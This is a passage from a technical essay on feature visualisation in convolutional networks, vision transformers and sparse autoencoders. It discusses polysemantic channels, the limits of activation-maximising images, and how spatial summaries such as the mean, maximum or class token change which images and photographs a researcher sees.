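In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use the layer below to distinguish these cases. In the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, channel 1660 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". They estimated how much each channel in the layer below contributes to channel 1660, separately for photographs of clocks and of cauliflowers. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, just under the 0.5 threshold below which they call a channel polysemantic.

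They then split the channel. Write A for the input that matters mainly for clocks, B for the input that matters mainly for cauliflowers, and S for the rest. One new channel receives A + S, another B + S and a third S alone. Adding the first two and subtracting the third restores the original sum:

(A + S) + (B + S) − S = A + B + S.

Averaged across all the polysemantic channels in that layer, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation on images of its own concept and −9% on images of the other concept. The second had 125% and −21%. A MACO image of the original channel 1660 contained both clock parts and cauliflower patterns. The images of the new channels separated the two better, though some faint cauliflower remained in the clock image.

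Exciting only the centre neuron would not separate clocks from cauliflowers, because every neuron in the channel has the same weights and so responds to both. If the contributions add up and both objects fit inside the receptive field, even a single neuron responds most to a picture that contains both, and the reader may invent a concept that joins them. If the objects compete for the same pixels, gradient ascent may draw only one, and the reader may give the channel too narrow a name.

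Matching the statistics of photographs doesn't automatically help either. Görgün and colleagues average the sorted activations of their reference images to get a single target. If half the references are clocks that activate a lower channel to 4 and half are cauliflowers that leave it at 0, the target is 2, which neither kind of photograph produces. Clustering the references first and making one image per cluster would avoid this.

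### Does the network treat the image like a photograph?

An optimised image may excite a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in an ordinary InceptionV1. They used class outputs because these have known meanings, such as "cat", and made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. Class outputs have no grid of positions, so there was no choice to make between centre neuron and whole channel.

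For each layer, they compared the activations produced by two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether the same activations are high and the same ones low. They then placed the result on a scale set by photographs:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

Here s_vis compares a photograph with a visualisation of its class, s_same compares two photographs of the same class, and s_diff compares photographs of different classes. If these correlations were 0.31, 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1, whereas a good visualisation should score close to 1.

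The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so by this measure a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a cat visualisation as to a photograph of an aeroplane. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the result. To test whether any unfamiliar picture would score badly, Geirhos and colleagues took new baselines from two other photograph collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in those collections still resembled one another much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

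The test compares a whole layer, including activations that have little effect on the class output, so low similarity doesn't mean that everything in a visualisation is misleading. If the sky behind an aeroplane doesn't matter to the class output, an optimised image should leave it out. This would lower the similarity, but it wouldn't be a mistake. Weighting activations by their effect on the target, as Görgün and colleagues do when they make images, would make the test more specific.

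Position may also contribute to the mismatch, because the correlation compares activations place by place. An image with scattered cat parts could excite the right channels in the wrong places. Repeating the test on channel averages would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout. For a centre neuron, a similar test could compare its image with patches of photographs that excite it, all the size of its receptive field.

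A misleading visualisation could also pass the test. Suppose a unit detects grass, but every training photograph of grass contains a cow. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but suggest the wrong feature. Learned priors may raise the score this way, by adding a feature's usual surroundings.

### How much a maximum can tell us

Even a perfect visualisation leaves much of a unit's behaviour unknown. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a user who knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, knows both values, and must predict the response to any other image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that for neural networks in general no method can guarantee a smaller error, and the same holds under several stronger assumptions.

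| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation closely? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as pixels brighten | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low enough |
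| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes, exactly | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, though some predictions may be right. For convex units, the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The main proof compares two units that share extremes. Suppose each has one input, brightness from 0 to 1, and outputs 0 at black and 10 at white. The first stays at 0 until brightness reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 10, while the second climbs to 10 by 0.5 and stays there. Their visualisations can be identical, but at a brightness of 0.5 one outputs 0 and the other 10, so any prediction based on the shared visualisation is wrong by at least 5 for one of them.

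When pixels are limited to values between −1 and 1, the best image for a linear unit with several inputs shows the sign of each weight but not its size, so it can mislead in the same way. For example, the filters (−0.5, 3, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1, −1.5) both reach their maximum of 4 at (−1, 1, −1) and their minimum of −4 at (1, −1, 1), but an all-white patch gives 2 with the first and −2 with the second.

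A regulariser can recover the missing information in this case, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. If we subtract 1.5 · Σ x_i² from the activation, the best image is one third of the filter. The first filter now gives roughly (−0.17, 1, −0.17) and the second (−0.5, 0.33, −0.5). But this works because we already know the units are linear.

These are worst-case results, and they don't establish how often training produces units that would fool a reader. The counterexamples are harder to dismiss because they are simple functions that a network could easily learn. But in the experiments described earlier, people predicted responses to extreme photographs better than chance, so the visualisations of many trained units must be less misleading than the worst case. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues found that people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less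 in the first steps of ascent (a rank correlation of −0.36). A measure of straightness over the whole path showed no such relation, so this evidence is preliminary.

The theorems also apply to showing the photographs that most activate a unit, because two units can share their top ten photographs and respond differently to others. Researchers can also build networks whose visualisations don't reflect their behaviour on photographs. A visualisation is therefore weak evidence about a network whose source one has reason to distrust.

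### Causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* defends optimisation mainly by arguing that it separates the causes of activation from their correlates. For the grass detector, a weakly regularised image might show grass without the cow that appears in every photograph.

As with the curve detectors, a pattern that drives the activation in a synthetic image is one cause of a high response, but it may not be the cause in photographs, and the image can't show what other causes exist. Synthetic images were also no more helpful to people than photographs in the occlusion experiment.

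Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations are useful for exploration but advise against using them for confirmation. This seems right, because an incomplete picture can suggest a good hypothesis but can't establish that the unit detects nothing else.

### Checks for each error

Diverse runs are the main check for missing facets and hidden mixtures. A facet that appears in 5% of random starts has a 37% chance of appearing at least once in nine runs and a 95% chance in 59. Starting from clusters of photographs, or adding the diversity term, may find it sooner. Each finished image should go through the network again with C and all transformations switched off, because a picture that differs from the others but barely activates the unit doesn't show a facet.

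Photographs from across the activation range can show what an extreme image leaves out. A researcher can rank a collection by the same objective that made the image, then draw random photographs from several bands between the lowest and highest activations. For the two brightness detectors, photographs of medium brightness would fall in the bottom band for one and the top band for the other. For unit 55, a lower band might include cars missing from the highest-ranked photographs. Collecting photographs by content, such as grass with and without cows, also helps because ranking alone won't separate things that always occur together. The similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues can then show whether the network processes the synthetic image like the photographs in the top band.

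Scoring each image under the other objective catches errors of position. This means recording the centre activation, the channel mean and the highest activation anywhere in the map for both images. If a channel image does not activate the centre neuron but activates other positions as strongly as the centre-neuron image activates its target, the copies of the feature are not aligned with the centre. If no position comes close to that level, crowding has probably weakened every copy. A centre-neuron image usually has a low channel mean because it holds only one copy, so it is fairer to compare that mean with the mean for photographs showing one clear instance of the feature than with the mean for a tiled image.

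An image that scores well under both objectives can still mislead about what the channel detects. The step detector's alternating image raises both the centre neuron's activation and the channel mean to 2, the highest value possible, yet it looks like an image optimised for a bar detector.

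## The same choice in vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

A vision transformer divides an image into patches instead of sliding filters over it, but the patches still form a grid of positions. The network turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that every later layer updates. ViT-B/16, a common model, divides a 224 × 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and gives each one a vector of 768 numbers. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch, which the final classifier uses as its input.

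### One patch, all patches or the class token

Write a[p, i] for the i-th number in the vector of patch p, and N for the number of patches. A researcher can maximise

J_patch = a[p₀, i],

J_mean = (1/N) · Σ_p a[p, i], or

J_class = a[class token, i].

Maximising a feature's activation at a single patch corresponds to the neuron objective, and maximising its mean over patches corresponds to the channel objective. Maximising it at the class token is more like maximising a class output, since the class token has no grid of positions.

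Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximised the sum over all patches, which is N times the mean. They regularised with total variation, jitter, random noise and random colour shifts. The pictures were readable when they excited the wide middle stage of a layer's feed-forward step, where each patch has 3,072 numbers. When they excited the narrower vectors that the attention step uses, high-frequency patterns dominated. They suspect that the network packs too many concepts into these vectors. A poor picture from a transformer may therefore be due to which numbers were excited within each patch, rather than which patches were included.

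### What attention and position embeddings change

Attention weakens the case for letting a single patch stand for all the others, as a centre neuron is supposed to stand for its channel. The argument for doing so is that every patch passes through the same weights. But in an attention step, each patch adds to its own vector a weighted average of information from all the patches, and the weighting depends on their contents. A patch's vector can therefore depend on the whole image, even in the first layer.

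A simple case shows what this does to the patch objective. Let each of 196 patches have a single brightness x between −1 and 1, and let attention weight all patches equally, so that

a_p = x_p + (1/196) · Σ_q x_q.

If we maximise the output at one patch, the gradient is about 1.005 at that patch and 0.005 at each of the others. The others brighten slowly, but ascent still ends with a completely white image, which also maximises the mean. An optimiser such as Adam, which enlarges weak but steady gradients, would reach it sooner. If we subtract a penalty of 0.05 · Σ x², the chosen patch stays white and the others stop at about 0.05, almost grey. So in a transformer, whether a one-patch image looks local can depend on the regulariser and the optimiser, whereas in an early convolutional layer the receptive field guarantees that it does.

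Trained networks may be more local than this example. Ghiasi and colleagues found that one feature in the fifth layer of ViT-B/16 was active on nearly all the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard standing on it. Patches kept this spatial detail until the last layer, where activation became fairly uniform across the image. When the researchers gave the classifier a single patch's vector from the last layer instead of the class token, it was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% using the class token. The three objectives will probably give similar pictures in that layer, but the choice between them matters more in earlier layers.

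Position embeddings are a separate problem. Without them, attention treats the patches as an unordered set, so shuffling the patches only shuffles the outputs and leaves their mean unchanged. The network then couldn't tell whether an eye was to the left or right of a nose, unless both fell within one patch. The network therefore adds a different vector to the patch at each position. With these vectors, a feature can depend on layout, but it can also behave differently in different places.

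Suppose a sky detector outputs ReLU(m + q), where m is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the patch looks like sky. The position term q is 0 in the top seven rows and −2 in the bottom seven. By Lucent's convention, the centre of this 14 × 14 grid is row 8, column 8. There, the output and its gradient are 0 for every image, so gradient ascent would produce no visualisation. The mean activation over the grid can still reach 0.5, because the detector works normally in the top half.

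Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how much position and context matter in CLIP's transformers. They enlarged each photograph by one patch in both directions and took two crops, one shifted diagonally by one patch from the other. For CLIP-B/16, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels, so only the position embeddings and the patches along the edges differ. They compared the two maps of the class token's attention over the shared region. Attention to ordinary patches would have to move about 2.5 patches on average to turn one map into the other. For a few patches with unusually long vectors, which earlier work links to information about the whole image, the distance was about 5.4 patches.

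Ro and colleagues applied the same test to individual features, using the five photographs that most activated each one. Many features stayed with the same content, but others moved. A single patch can reasonably represent a stable feature. For a feature that moves, the centre patch is an arbitrary choice, and the mean or maximum over patches is safer because neither depends on where the activation falls.

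Even a stable map may not show what lies at each patch. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) treated each patch's vector as if it were the class token and scored it for the correct class. Patches on the object scored higher on average than background patches in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, but in only 2.0% for CLIP-B/16 and 1.4% for DeiT-S/16. DeiT-S/16 is an ordinary classifier, so the reversal isn't limited to CLIP. Schaffer et al. also proved that a toy transformer can implement the same optimal classification rule whether the object or the background patches score higher.

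If we excited the "elephant" direction at CLIP's centre patch, the elephant might therefore appear everywhere except the centre. This prediction is untested, and it may not hold for features that don't match a class or a caption.

### Where the autoencoder comes in

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which they can approximately rebuild the original vector. Ideally, each number, called a feature, responds to one thing.

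The spatial summary can come before or after the autoencoder. *SALVE* first averages a convolutional network's activations across positions, so the autoencoder receives one vector per image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mainly uses CLIP's class token, which is also a single vector per image. By contrast, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains on the vectors of randomly sampled patches, so each feature has a map of activations that the researcher can summarise later.

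The order of encoding and averaging matters when the autoencoder has a threshold. Suppose a feature outputs ReLU(s − 1), where s measures how well a vector matches the feature. One patch has s = 11 and the other 195 have s = 0. Encoding each patch first gives an activation of 10 at one patch and a mean of about 0.05. Averaging first gives s = 11/196, or about 0.06, which is below the threshold of 1, so the feature outputs 0. If every patch has s = 2, both orders give 1. Averaging first can therefore remove the feature's response to a small object while leaving its response to a widespread texture unchanged.

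The class token avoids a plain average, but in early layers it may hold little information. When Ghiasi and colleagues kept it out of the first 11 of ViT-B/16's 12 layers, the network still classified 78.61% of images correctly. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that in the first layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, the class token activated about 3 autoencoder features, compared with about 57 for the average token. A class-token picture from such a layer would probably show very little.

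### Four recent choices

Park, Kang and colleagues visualised features of a network trained on microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease (*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, 2026). Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues described features in words instead of pictures (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). The table compares these two studies with *SALVE* and with Zhu and Cangelosi's work across several architectures.

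| Study | Network | Spatial summary | Regularisers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Custom convolutional network with a 64 × 64 map | Autoencoder at every position, then the mean | Fourier weighting, penalties on wave strength and pixel brightness, jitter, rotation, scaling | Recognisable cell structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus |
| *SALVE* | ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 | Mean over positions (ResNet-18) or class token (ViT), then autoencoder | Penalties on squared pixel values and total variation, padding, jitter, scaling, rotation | A golf-ball texture from ResNet-18; heat maps only for the ViT |
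| Ferrando and colleagues | Image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B | Autoencoder at every patch, then typically the mean, to rank photographs | None, because no image is optimised | Written descriptions, best when steering and photographs were combined |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | MobileNet, InceptionV3, ResNet50V2 and ViT-B/16 | In the ViT, one hidden dimension combined over all tokens | Fourier representation, jitter, scaling, rotation | More diffuse pictures from the ViT than from the convolutional networks |

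Park and colleagues chose a convolutional network over a transformer because a convolutional network's features are easier to tie to places in the image. They made 48 pictures for each feature, combining four frequency weightings, four jitter settings from 4 to 16 pixels and three random starts, and optimised each picture for 2,048 steps. This is more than most studies provide, and it lets readers see which details remain when the settings change.

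When they compare cells, they rescale each image's averaged vector to a fixed length so that the number of cells in view matters less. The pictures, however, are optimised to maximise the average itself, which rises with every extra copy of a structure. The brightness penalty counteracts this by favouring a dark background. How crowded the mitochondria look may therefore depend on the balance between the two, and readers shouldn't take it as part of the feature.

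The autoencoder also has a gate that switches each feature fully on or off, so there is no gradient to follow. During optimisation, the researchers replaced the gate with a smooth curve, so positions where the gate would be closed can still add a little to the average. Running the finished picture through the original gate would show how many of the 4,096 positions are active.

*SALVE* maximises

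φ_l(x) − λ_L2 · ‖x‖² − λ_TV · TV(x),

where φ_l(x) is the activation of feature l for image x. The formula contains no sum over positions, so one could easily take the result for the picture of a single unit. But the autoencoder receives the average of ResNet-18's last map, which has 7 × 7 = 49 positions at the usual input size. Its encoder is also linear, so encoding the average gives the same number as encoding all 49 positions and averaging the results. The golf-ball picture is therefore a whole-channel image, for a weighted mixture of the layer's 512 channels instead of just one.

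The encoder has no ReLU, so its features can be negative. *SALVE* picks as the dominant feature for a class the one whose average activation has the largest absolute value. If that average were negative, maximising φ_l would show the opposite of what the class contains, and one would have to minimise φ_l instead.

Ferrando and colleagues steer the encoder by adding a feature's vector at every position as it processes a plain white image, then prompt the attached language model to describe the image. They compare these descriptions with ones based on the five photographs that score highest for the feature, and with ones from a hybrid method that uses both. To grade a description, they generate new images from it and test whether those images score higher for the feature than random photographs do. For Gemma 3, the generated images scored higher 67.5% of the time with steering alone, 79.1%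 with photographs and heat maps, and 83.8% with the hybrid.

Steering did better on background features. Among the 300 features on which steering and photographs differed most in one of the scores, descriptions based on photographs with heat maps described a background feature as an animal 125 times. For example, the model described a feature for branches as a bird on a branch. Hiding everything except the active patches reduced these errors to 23 for Gemma 3, and steering produced none. Much of the problem therefore comes from how the photographs are displayed.

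Steering may have an advantage on backgrounds because it adds the feature at all 4,096 positions of Gemma 3's grid, much as a channel objective fills a picture with copies. A language model might well describe the result as a surface or a dense cluster even if the feature normally responds to one small object. Adding the vector to only a small block of patches would test this. Grading the generated images by their mean over patches introduces a similar bias, because it favours descriptions that produce images filled with the feature.

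Zhu and Cangelosi link the diffuse look of their transformer pictures to attention, which connects distant patches. The pictures show dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers, and by the fifth they are complex and organised across the whole frame. Combining all tokens could also spread a feature over the frame, but this can't fully explain the effect, because the class-output pictures were diffuse too and a class output has no positions to combine. Two other differences could contribute. Zhu and Cangelosi excited the 768-number vectors between layers instead of the wider feed-forward stage that worked best for Ghiasi and colleagues, and ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many weights as the largest of their convolutional networks. One-patch pictures made from the same layers with the same settings would show how much of the spread comes from combining tokens.

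### Which photographs count as top examples

As with channels, the summary also decides which photographs a researcher looks at. Consider two photographs and a feature with one activation for each of ViT-B/16's 196 patches:

| Activations | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at one patch, 0 elsewhere | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1 at every patch | 1 | 1 |

The mean again ranks the photograph that the feature fills higher, and the single patch would need an activation of 196 to match it. The maximum ranks the photograph with the small, strong instance higher, but one outlier patch is enough to put a photograph at the top. The weighted mixture that Zhou and colleagues used on DINOv3 also ranks the small, strong instance higher here, by 3.04 to 1.

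The choice matters most in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that features there are often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole photograph reveals little about them. The study shows the most active patches instead. That works well for local features, but because of attention, something outside a patch may cause the activation within it. For the features that moved in the tests of Ro and colleagues, a cropped patch could mislead, and the whole photograph with its activation map would be a better guide.

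Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, let the number of patches depend on the feature. They take the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four. This selects four patches in the table's first photograph and 157 in the second. They then raise or lower the feature at those patches and use a decoder to turn the changed vectors back into an image. Because they start from a real photograph, their method does not favour filling the frame with copies.

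They developed this method because top photographs can be ambiguous even when the ranking is sensible. Two features may be active on the same part of the same birds, one responding to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. To measure how much each kind of evidence helps, they asked an AI model which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. On bird photographs with DINOv3, the model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the top examples, 73.0% when it also saw photographs with low activation, and 74.8% when it saw the edited images as well. On ImageNet, adding the edited images to the top and low-activation photographs lowered the score from 76.9% to 76.2%.

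Photographs with low activation take little extra work to include, and for features that are never negative, their selection depends less on whether patch activations are summarised by the mean or the maximum. If such a feature is zero at every patch in a photograph, its mean and maximum are both zero, so the two rankings agree on which photographs lack it entirely.
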